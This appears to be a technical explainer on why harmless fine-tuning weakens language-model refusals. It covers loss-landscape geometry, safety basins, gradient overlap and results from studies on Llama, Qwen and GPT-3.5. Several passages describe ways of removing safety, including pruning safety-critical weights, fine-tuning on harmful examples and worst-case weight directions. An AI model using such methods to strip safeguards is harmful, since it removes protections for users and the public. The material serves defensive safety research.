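# Why Harmless Fine-Tuning Weakens Language Model Safety: The Geometry of the Loss Landscape

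## How harmless training data weakens refusals

Before releasing a large language model, developers pre-train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malware or fraud scripts. The result is called an aligned model. Companies and researchers often fine-tune an aligned model, which means training it a little more on examples of the work they want it to do. Fine-tuning is called benign when the examples contain nothing harmful and nobody intends to weaken the model's safety. Even benign fine-tuning often weakens safety. After training on ordinary instructions or school maths problems, many aligned models answer harmful requests that they used to refuse.

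### The evidence

The finding goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who tested Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Llama's roughly seven billion weights are openly available, while the researchers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's paid service. Much of the paper concerns deliberate attacks, but the benign tests used two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Alpaca has 52,000 examples generated by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks. The researchers first searched both collections for sensitive phrases and removed the safety-related examples (1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly) to imitate a user who gives safety no thought.

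Qi and colleagues trained each model for one epoch (one pass through the data). For Llama-2, they used Meta's recommended settings and full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 received the policy, the request, the response and a scoring guide, and rated each response from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model fully carries out the request). They reported the average rating as the harmfulness score and the share of responses rated 5 as the harmfulness rate.

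| Model | Training data | Harmfulness score, before → after | Harmfulness rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt for each dataset before and after training, so the prompt cannot account for the rise.

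Harmless data weakens refusals only partially. When the same group trained the models on 100 openly harmful examples instead, the harmfulness rate reached 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2. The measured damage also depends on the test. On AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases of apology. After Alpaca training, the share of harmful answers on this test rose from 0.8% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only from 0% to 5.2% for Llama-2. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further, but more epochs did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% after one epoch of Alpaca to 23.0% after five, probably because an overfitted model is also worse at composing a harmful answer. Safety also eroded unevenly across categories, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning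 consistently among the weaker ones.

Newer models have the same weakness. Researchers now usually measure it by the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%.

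Fine-tuning on maths problems can weaken refusals as much as fine-tuning on general instructions, even though maths problems have much less to do with complying with whatever the user asks. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and had another model rate the harmfulness of their responses to AdvBench from 1 to 5. Under full fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42, compared with 2.92 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. LLaMA-3.2-3B's score rose only from 1.11 to 1.38 on the same maths problems, and Alpaca raised it more, to 1.76. The effect of harmless data therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

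### Cheaper training and unreliable judges

Most people who adapt a model use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is called the rank. At r = 16, the addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W.

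The small change LoRA makes to a model sometimes preserves its refusals, but not always. In the GSM8K experiment, LLaMA-3.2-3B finished at 1.10 with LoRA, no worse than where it began, but Qwen3-1.7B finished at 3.63, slightly above its result with full fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues had found LoRA somewhat more harmful than full fine-tuning for Llama-2 on Alpaca, with a harmfulness rate of 25.2% against 16.1%. However, they followed the recommended settings for LoRA, which use a higher learning rate and a smaller batch size, and these may explain the gap more than LoRA itself does.

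The strongest reason for scepticism comes from Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They applied LoRA to four models with between one and eight billion weights, using five benign datasets and four combinations of settings, and followed each run for five epochs. Safety generally worsened in the first and second epochs and then recovered. Both eight-billion-weight models ended about as safe as they started, a four-billion-weight Qwen model that had started with poor safety improved, and only the smallest Llama model became more harmful on average. Task accuracy was usually highest at the last epoch, so a practitioner would probably keep that version.

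They also found a problem with the measurement. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began to give one-letter or one-word replies to harmful prompts too, and Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Some of the reported loss of safety is therefore a loss of coherence. This problem probably doesn't invalidate the 2023 result, because Alpaca and Dolly train a model to write in full sentences, and a rating of 5 required a response that carried out the request, which a single letter cannot do. Qi and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human raters. When responses were classed only as harmful or harmless, the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

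The effect is real, but its size varies greatly with the model, data and training method. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes: neural networks' general tendency to forget earlier training, and a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Neither suggestion lets us calculate how much safety a given model will lose on a given dataset. Geometric accounts are meant to make that possible, and they require some calculus.

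### Weights as a point, losses as surfaces

A model with seven billion weights is a point in a space of seven billion dimensions, one for each weight. Fine-tuning moves the point from its starting position w by a displacement D, the list of all the changes to the weights.

Two surfaces lie over this space. The height of the first is the task loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct answers in the fine-tuning data, so it is low where the model gives those answers high probability. The height of the second is the safety loss, which is the same quantity for harmful prompts paired with the responses the developer wants, mostly refusals. Training on maths problems moves the model downhill on the task surface without using the safety loss. Refusals weaken if the same changes to the model also raise the safety loss.

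The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and training takes many small steps in roughly the opposite direction. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It describes curvature, which is how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes all of it.

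The Fisher information matrix describes curvature in terms of the model's outputs. For an answer sampled from the model in response to a prompt, let s be the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. The Fisher matrix F is the average of ssᵀ over many prompts and answers. For any parameter displacement D, DᵀFD is the average of (s·D)², so it is never negative, and it is large when a small move along D greatly changes the probabilities of the model's answers. If the prompts are harmful, the directions in which F is largest (its leading eigenvectors) are the safety-sensitive directions.

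### How much safety a small move costs

For a short displacement, any smooth loss has a standard approximation built from its slope and its curvature. With g for the gradient of the safety loss at the aligned weights and H for its Hessian,

change in safety loss ≈ g·D + ½ DᵀHD,

with an error that shrinks as the cube of the length of D.

There is a condition under which this becomes simpler. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one wherever the weights are. Differentiating that fact once shows that s averages to zero over the model's own answers. Differentiating it again shows that the Hessian of minus the log-probability, averaged over those same answers, equals F. Now suppose that the aligned model already responds to harmful prompts exactly as the developer's reference responses do, with the same probabilities. An average over the reference responses is then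 an average over the model's own answers. It follows that g = 0 and H = F, which leaves

change in safety loss ≈ ½ DᵀFD.

Springer and colleagues derive the same formula in a different way, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They describe the condition as idealised and show that their main results still hold under a weaker one.

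The condition deserves some suspicion. Developers train for helpfulness and safety together, and at the lowest point of a combined loss the two slopes cancel each other out. Neither has to be zero. From such a point, a step that improves only helpfulness goes uphill on the safety surface at once, which is one way to give a precise meaning to the tension that Qi and colleagues suspected. It is safer, then, to keep both terms and to use F as an approximation to H near the optimum:

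change in safety loss ≈ g·D + ½ DᵀFD.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, its safety Fisher matrix is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, and g is zero. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the safety loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.00005, ten thousand times less. If fine-tuning moves the second weight by 0.0995 and the first by just 0.01, the total distance is still about 0.1. The safety loss rises by about 0.005, almost entirely because of the small change in the first weight.

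If the safety loss also has a slope of 2 along the first weight, the same displacement raises the loss by a further 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, four times the curvature's contribution. If the first weight had moved the other way, the slope would have lowered the loss by 0.02 instead. Halving the displacement halves the slope's contribution but quarters the curvature's, so for very small displacements even a slight slope along D outweighs the curvature.

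The loss doesn't translate directly into an attack success rate (ASR), because it changes smoothly while a judge labels each finished answer either safe or unsafe. A model can become somewhat less likely to refuse without any verdict changing, and then a small further drop can make it fail on many prompts.

### Why unrelated learning should be harmless

If the safety loss is sensitive to only a few directions, an update in almost any direction barely changes it. Springer and colleagues calculate that when an update points in a random direction in n dimensions, a share d/n of its squared length falls, on average, within a set of d sensitive directions. Suppose n is seven billion and, generously, that a thousand directions are sensitive, each with a curvature of 100, while the rest are flat. A random step of length 1 then raises the safety loss by about 0.000007 on average. A step of the same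 length along one sensitive direction would raise it by 50 if the quadratic approximation still held at that distance.

Some evidence suggests that safety sits in a small part of the network. Springer and colleagues cite earlier pruning experiments in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. In a model with seven billion weights, 3% is still 210 million, so this supports the idea that safety depends on a handful of directions less strongly than it may seem to. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on a hundred maths problems also nearly tripled its harmfulness score, whereas refusals should have been unaffected if safety sat in such a small part of the network.

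At least one assumption in the calculation must therefore be wrong. The task determines the fine-tuning updates, so they are not random, and they affect the same layers that produce refusals. The sensitive directions can also turn as the weights change, which a calculation made only at the starting point misses. The quadratic formula is accurate only for small weight changes, so it matters how far the weights can move before they leave the safety basin, the region around the aligned weights where the model still refuses about as well as before.

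## The region of weights in which refusals survive

Aligned models can keep refusing harmful requests after surprisingly large random changes to their weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of four openly available models. The models kept refusing until the noise reached a certain size, and then their refusals collapsed. The paper introduced the term "safety basin" for the region of weights in which refusals survive. This tolerance for noise is puzzling because fine-tuning can remove refusals even though it usually changes the weights much less.

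### How to draw a safety landscape

A safety landscape is a plot of the ASR against the change in a model's weights. Peng and colleagues draw one in four steps:

1. They draw a random number from a normal distribution for every weight. Together, these numbers form a direction in weight space.
2. They rescale the direction layer by layer, so that its length within each layer equals the length of that layer's own weights. (Length here means the square root of the sum of squares.)
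3. They add α times this direction to the weights, for about 20 values of α between −0.5 and 0.5.
4. At each value of α, they give the model the first 80 prompts of AdvBench and measure the ASR, counting an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock refusal phrase.

Some layers have much larger weights than others, so without the second step, the same noise could swamp one layer and barely affect another. After rescaling, α = 0.1 changes each layer by a tenth of its own length, which also makes different models easier to compare.

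Peng and colleagues applied this method to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model built on Llama-2. All four landscapes had a flat floor around α = 0, where the ASR stayed about as low as in the original model, and an edge beyond which it rose sharply. The floors differed in width and depth. The landscapes had the same shape when the researchers measured the ASR with a safety classifier instead of refusal phrases, and when they used a second set of harmful prompts.

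Outside the basin, the attacks counted as successful include both harmful answers and gibberish. At α = −0.25 along one direction, Llama-2 solved an arithmetic problem correctly and fluently explained how to create and distribute computer viruses, which it had refused to do at α = 0. This is a real loss of safety. At α = ±0.5 it produced gibberish, which counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrases. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar problem with one-word answers. However, the model's text stayed fluent until α reached about ±0.4, so gibberish doesn't explain the basin's edge.

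*AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the set of changes to the weights, along two random directions, that keep the attack success rate below a chosen threshold. It also proposes a way to confine training to a narrow basin.

### Why the floor looks flat

The quadratic approximation of the safety loss is a bowl that rises as soon as the weights move. A flat floor may still be consistent with this, because scoring each answer as a pass or a fail can hide small increases in the loss.

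Suppose that the log-odds of a model refusing a certain prompt start at 4, a 98% chance of refusing, and fall by 100α² as the weights move. The chance is still 95% at α = 0.1, but it falls to 50% at α = 0.2 and below 1% at α = 0.3. If the model always gives its more likely response, it will refuse until α reaches 0.2 and give a harmful answer beyond that. If most prompts have similar starting odds, the ASR for the whole set will also stay flat and then rise sharply. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a model's safety without changing its ASR.

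Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) observed this difference in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. Their landscapes had flat floors when they scored the model's written answers as right or wrong, but curved smoothly when they used a test based on likelihoods. They accept that the scoring contributes to the flat floor, but argue that it doesn't fully explain it. As evidence, they added noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B nine times and asked each version for a strategy to hack into a government database. Each version always chose its most likely next word, so any difference between the answers came from the noise. The wording changed, but all nine versions refused. Chen and colleagues conclude that the basin preserves an answer's meaning even when its words change.

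This reply is only partly convincing. It shows that the noise was large enough to change some of the model's word choices. But the answers Chen and colleagues print all begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with" and differ only after that. The opening words largely determine whether a model refuses, and a simple threshold on those words would produce the same result. The example also uses only one prompt.

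Scoring methods may also explain a disagreement about whether only safety has a basin. Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2 on multiple-choice questions in algebra, history and foreign policy. The scores changed gradually and sometimes peaked away from α = 0, so they concluded that the basin is peculiar to safety. Chen and colleagues also found basins for general knowledge, maths and coding, and attribute the difference to Peng and colleagues' use of likelihoods. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B's maths score stayed at exactly 84% until the noise reached 0.0015 per weight. Its coding score fell from 88% with no noise to 80% at 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Basins are probably not unique to safety, but some abilities decline more gradually than others.

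### Measuring the basin with VISAGE

Peng and colleagues summarise a landscape in a single number, the VISAGE score. If S(α) is the ASR after a move of size α, then

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)], over α drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, where S(α) < 100.

A higher score means the surrounding weights are safer. Peng and colleagues average the result over three random directions because using more, up to eight, barely changed it.

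Taken literally, the condition at the end of the formula excludes points where every attack succeeds. A model with an ASR of 0 up to α = 0.1 and 100 beyond would therefore get the same perfect score as a model whose ASR stayed at 0 up to α = 0.4. The edges of real basins slope a little, so a wider floor does raise the score somewhat. Still, VISAGE mainly measures the basin's average depth, and Peng and colleagues suggest measuring width separately in future work.

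The VISAGE score also depends heavily on the system prompt. Removing the default prompt from an earlier version of Mistral lowered its score from 74.11 to 20.78. Llama-3 scored 90.40 with Llama-2's system prompt and 81.10 with none.

Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE as a way to predict how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning, whatever the training data. To test this, they fully fine-tuned two models for five epochs on small sets of harmful examples from Qi and colleagues. The table gives the ASR on all 520 AdvBench prompts.

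| Model | VISAGE | Before training | 10 harmful examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

They also trained both models on the 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones. The ASR ended at 0.2% for Llama-2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. In their plot of Llama-2's path on a landscape, training on the harmful examples alone moved the model further from its starting point with each epoch and eventually out of the basin, while the mixed training kept it inside.

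This is weak evidence that VISAGE predicts anything. Llama-2 has the higher score and the lower ASR in every column, but a meaningless score would also put two models in the right order half the time. The gap after training is at most four percentage points, and Vicuna was already 2.3 points worse before training. Vicuna's VISAGE is also uncertain, since the paper's comparison of system prompts lists it as 77.37 instead of 73.26. All of this training used harmful data, so the results are weak evidence about harmless data.

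In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured VISAGE for two models and then trained them on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a harmless dataset. Qwen2.5-7B had the higher score, 78.5 against 67.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, but it lost more safety. Its ASR rose from 2.1% to 12.7%, while Llama's rose from 3.2% to 9.8%. In a longer experiment, they used LoRA to train the models on four harmless datasets in a row. This time Qwen did better, with an average ASR of 36.7% against 44.2%, though both averages varied widely. The VISAGE scores are also harder to compare because the range of α was chosen separately for each model.

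VISAGE seems to detect damage after it has happened, but there is little reason so far to trust it to predict damage. Training on the random Dolly examples lowered VISAGE from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen and from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama.

### Larger models have wider basins

Larger models have wider basins. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models. The smallest, with half a billion weights, barely had a basin, while the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

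Chen and colleagues infer that larger models should lose less when fine-tuned. They support this with an experiment on a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. They trained one copy normally and another with random noise added to its weights at every step, which widened its basin. After they fine-tuned both on Alpaca, each copy was worse at predicting its original training text. The loss on that text rose by 0.55 for the normal copy and by 0.40 for the copy with the wider basin.

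This is better evidence than a comparison of existing models, because the researchers changed the basin's width themselves. However, it concerns general language ability in a tiny model that never learned to refuse anything. Size does not reliably protect a model either, since the Llama model that became so unsafe in Guo and colleagues' experiment had eight billion weights.

### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

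The basin describes what happens when the weights move in random directions, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that training moves them differently. They note that a training path lies within a very small part of weight space and that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to it. They therefore had to plot their fine-tuning runs along the line between the original model and the trained one.

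Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of direction. They tested random directions by adding noise of the same typical size to every weight, without rescaling each layer. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score stayed perfect until the noise reached 0.001 per weight.

To find the worst-case direction, they used gradients to search for the weight change of a fixed size that did the most harm. In that direction, every ability they tested had already collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

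The results for fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes and depended on the training data. Chen and colleagues call training "benign" only when the data is similar to what the model has already seen. Their example is Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official later version of the same model, and the landscape in its direction looked much like the landscape in a random direction. Training on Alpaca, which is usually considered benign, gave a narrower and sharper basin. In the direction given by ten training steps on harmful AdvBench data, safety collapsed quickly while other abilities survived. Chen and colleagues also compared training on code with hidden security flaws to training on sound code. The safety basin was much narrower in the direction of the flawed code, although general knowledge held up equally well in both directions.

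They also measured how far various kinds of training move the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, they put the radius of its basin at about 251, which is the noise per weight (0.003) multiplied by the square root of the number of weights (about seven billion).

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Official later version (Qwen2.5-7B-1M) | 152.06 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
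| Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Harmful AdvBench data, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 |

Chen and colleagues take these distances as confirmation that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but they also show that staying within this radius doesn't keep a model safe. The AdvBench run moved the weights toward a collapse of safety, even though the official update moved them about 2,000 times further. The radius applies to random changes in the weights, and is a poor guide to the effects of changes made by training.

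Chen and colleagues also checked that their random directions were typical, using the Clopper–Pearson bound, which calculates how common a property must be from how often it appears in a sample. For example, if fewer than 95.5% of directions were safe, the chance of drawing 100 safe ones in a row would be below 1%. From 100,000 samples, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01.

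That noise level is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, in which the safety score stays constant only up to 0.001 and coding fails completely at 0.006. The paper also gives the noise level for another safety result as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. A tenfold error in the appendix would explain both discrepancies. Whatever the noise level was, the test can show only that dangerous directions are rare, not that training avoids them, because a sample of random directions would almost never include the ones training follows.

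### A limit on the damage from any fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues also prove a result that covers every direction, including the worst. Let P be the average safety score of the aligned model after adding random noise of size σ to each weight, with scores running from 0 to 1. Let P′ be the same average for the fine-tuned model, and let ‖D‖ be the distance that fine-tuning moved the weights. Then

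P′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − ‖D‖/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof uses randomised smoothing, a technique developed to protect image classifiers from tampered inputs. The noisy versions of the aligned model form a cloud of points around its weights, and those of the fine-tuned model form a second cloud. If the centres are close together compared with σ, the clouds overlap almost completely, so the average score over one can't differ much from the average over the other, however jagged the landscape is. A larger basin helps because σ can be larger while P stays high.

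The theorem assumes only that the score is bounded and that the noise is normal, independent and equally large for every weight. But it guarantees the model's average score under noise, not the score of the fine-tuned model that people would use. A developer could add noise once and release the result. Chen and colleagues offer another inequality for this case, but it requires a score that changes smoothly with the weights, so it doesn't cover pass-or-fail scores. They report that a single draw of noise gives results similar to an average over many draws.

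The larger problem is that the guarantee runs out almost immediately. With P = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the values that Chen and colleagues use for Qwen2.5-7B, it works out as follows:

| Distance moved | Guaranteed average safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.006 | 24% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

The larger Alpaca run moved the weights by 3.14, more than a thousand times σ, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful about it. Even the AdvBench run, which moved them by 0.071, is far outside the guaranteed region. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the runs they measured falls within this region, and explain that the theorem has to allow for the worst possible direction.

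They hope that larger models will close the gap, because basins grow with model size and very wide networks need smaller weight changes to learn a new task. But to guarantee an average score of even 50% after the Alpaca run, with P still at 0.9, σ would have to be about 2.5, roughly 800 times its present value. Going from seven billion weights to 32 billion only about doubled the basin's width.

### How harmless training leaves the basin

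In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) mapped how ASR changes along the directions that harmless training takes. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B to refuse until its ASR on 100 AdvBench prompts was zero. Fine-tuning this model on GSM8K raised the ASR to 11%, on Alpaca to 32%, and on Dolly to 52%. For GSM8K and Alpaca, they plotted the ASR on a plane, with one axis following the fine-tuning and the other following the earlier safety training. The aligned model sat in a narrow valley of low ASR, close enough to the edge that harmless training could move it out.

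Perin and colleagues moved the aligned model to a flatter part of the plane before fine-tuning it. The attack success rate was then only 9% after training on Alpaca and zero after training on GSM8K. This suggests that the model's position in the valley contributed to the damage, at least for this one model. The plot alone is weaker evidence, because the fine-tuned models were less safe than the original and so the plot had to contain an edge somewhere.

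The same loss surface can have a wide basin in random directions and a nearby edge in others. The model in the earlier made-up example has seven billion weights and a thousand sensitive directions, each with a curvature of 100. If the quadratic approximation holds throughout, a random move of length 251 raises the safety loss by about 0.45, and so does a move of length 0.095 along a single sensitive direction.

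Suppose that fine-tuning moves this model by 3.14, as the larger Alpaca run did to Qwen2.5-7B. This move would raise the safety loss by 0.45 if only 0.09% of its squared length lay in the sensitive directions, which is still more than 6,000 times the share a random move would put there. So even a slight tendency for training to move toward the sensitive directions is enough to weaken refusals. The gradient of the new task may have that tendency from the start, or the curvature of the task loss may bend the path toward those directions later, an effect called curvature coupling.

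## When task gradients overlap with safety-sensitive directions

The simplest geometric explanation for weakened refusals is that the first steps of fine-tuning already increase the safety loss. Whether they do depends mainly on the angle between the gradients of the task loss and the safety loss at the aligned weights.

### The effect of one training step

Call the two gradients g_task and g_safe. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by D = −η g_task. Putting this into the approximation for the safety loss gives

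change in safety loss ≈ −η (g_task · g_safe) + ½ η² g_taskᵀ F g_task.

For a small enough step, the first term dominates unless the gradients are perpendicular. If they point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the safety loss rises immediately. If they point in similar directions, learning the task makes the model safer. The dot product is the same whichever gradient comes first, so safety training can damage other abilities in the same way. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses this argument to protect general abilities while a model learns to refuse.

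Suppose a model has two weights, with g_safe = (2, 0) and g_task = (−0.5, 3). The angle between the gradients is about 99 degrees, so they are nearly perpendicular, and their dot product is −1. With η = 0.01, one step moves the weights by (0.005, −0.03). The task loss falls by about 0.09, while the slope of the safety loss raises that loss by 0.01. If F is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, as in the earlier example, curvature raises the safety loss by another 0.00125. If the task gradient stays the same, then after ten steps the slope has added 0.1 and the curvature 0.125.

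Curvature can raise the safety loss even if the aligned model starts at the lowest point of that loss, where g_safe is zero. A task gradient that points partly along the safety-sensitive directions moves the weights along them from the first step. The distance grows in proportion to training time, so the safety loss grows with the square of training time. Springer and colleagues call this the first-order regime. They associate it with tasks that directly change safety behaviour, but focus on tasks whose gradients start out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions.

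Most fine-tuning uses an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the first step doesn't follow the gradient exactly. The same calculation works if we replace −η g_task with the actual change in the weights.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

On average, a random update puts d/n of its squared length into d sensitive directions, where n is the number of weights. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each coordinate of a random one contributes 1/n on average, and d of them contribute d/n. Rotating the axes doesn't change the distribution of random directions, so the same share applies to any fixed d-dimensional subspace. For 100 sensitive directions in a model with seven billion weights, the share is about 1.4 parts in 100 million. Springer and colleagues also prove that large departures from this average become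 exponentially less likely as d grows.

The cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.000012 when n is seven billion. A measured cosine of 0.001 is close to zero, but it is about 80 times the size expected by chance.

Bach and colleagues compared the gradients of Dolly examples with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pre-trained ones. Over all the weights, the cosines were close to zero. They then looked only at the 1,000 weights that alignment training had changed most in each part of the network. The average cosines were between 0.10 and 0.28 in two parts of Qwen2.5-7B's final layer, but about −0.004 in the middle layers. With 1,000 weights, chance gives about 0.03. The apparent overlap between gradients and something learned in alignment can therefore depend on which weights a researcher includes.

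### Why task gradients are not random

The way a network computes its gradients gives a reason to expect overlap. Consider a layer that multiplies its input x, a list of a few thousand numbers, by a weight matrix W. For one token (a word or part of a word), the gradient with respect to W is exᵀ, where e is the error signal that training passes back from the loss. The dot product of the gradients for two tokens is then

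(e₁ · e₂)(x₁ · x₂).

Two gradients overlap when both their inputs and their error signals overlap. Maths problems and harmful requests differ in content, but they use the same language and chat format, and in both cases the model has to choose how to begin its reply. Their inputs to a layer are therefore unlikely to be perpendicular. If the maths data trains the model to start answering immediately and the safety data trains it to start with an apology, the error signals will partly oppose each other.

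Even slightly opposed error signals can make the gradients overlap much more than random directions would. If the inputs have a cosine of 0.5 and the error signals a cosine of −0.02, the gradients have a cosine of −0.01. In a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is about 40 times the typical size of the cosine between two random directions.

Researchers use the word "direction" for two different things. A direction in weight space is a list of changes to the model's weights, while a direction in activation space is a pattern in the few thousand numbers that a layer computes as it processes a prompt. Changing a layer's weights W by ΔW changes its output for an input x by ΔWx, so the same weight change can have a large effect on one prompt and none on another. In experiments on synthetic data, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that safety training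 is selective in roughly this way. It makes small changes to certain weights so that unsafe inputs fall into the null space of those weights, the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero.

An overlap in activation space therefore suggests an overlap between gradients but doesn't establish one. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared the activation direction associated with reasoning to the one that separates refusing from complying. The cosines were consistently negative, averaging about 0.13 in magnitude, so moving activations toward reasoning moved them slightly away from refusal. A conclusion about gradients would also require the error signals.

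### Deleting and freezing the weights that matter for safety

The 3% figure comes from pruning experiments by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, which used the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat. They scored each weight's importance by multiplying its value by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and taking the absolute value. This estimates how much the loss would change if they set the weight to zero.

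They scored each weight twice, once on refusals of harmful AdvBench requests and once on ordinary Alpaca examples with the safety-related ones removed. They then deleted the weights that scored highly for safety but not for general usefulness. Deleting less than 3% of the smaller model's weights raised the attack success rate to close to 100%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

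To stop the model refusing without losing too much accuracy, the researchers had to spare the weights that general tasks need. When they deleted the highest-scoring safety weights, the model stopped refusing, but its accuracy also fell to about 35%. They repeated the experiment with ranks, which are the separate components that add up to a weight matrix. Deleting only the top safety component out of 4,096 in each matrix cut accuracy to 38%. When they removed only the part of the safety components that was perpendicular to the important utility components, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to as much as 71% while accuracy was still 58%. The most important safety components therefore also support general ability, but a smaller part of them matters mostly for safety.

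Wei and colleagues then tested whether freezing the weights with the highest safety scores would preserve refusals when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model on a few Alpaca examples.

| Share of weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

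These rates are far above the 5.2% that Qi and colleagues measured on AdvBench after training Llama-2 on all of Alpaca, so the absolute numbers should be read with caution. The rows can still be compared with each other, and freezing almost half of the weights, including those most important for safety, made no difference after 50 examples.

Wei and colleagues suggest that training builds new routes around the frozen safety mechanism, but a simpler geometric explanation is also possible. Their scores estimate the effect of deleting a weight, which is usually a much larger change than fine-tuning makes. A weight with a small value gets a low score even if the safety loss is very steep along it. The sensitive directions can also combine small changes to millions of weights, and freezing some of those weights leaves the others free to change.

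### Low-rank safety gradients

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, while utility gradients span a much broader one. They also find that the two subspaces are often negatively correlated, and that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction.

In *Safety at One Shot*, an overlapping team (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the rank of the gradient from a refusal example in four models. They split the gradient matrix in each layer into components ordered by size. The 20 largest components, out of thousands, held 86% of the gradient's squared length in Llama-2-7B-chat, 92% in Llama-3.1-8B, 94% in Mistral-7B and 95% in Qwen2.5-7B. They also compared gradients from single general-purpose refusals with the average gradient over a set of safety examples. The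 similarity ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means that the main directions coincide.

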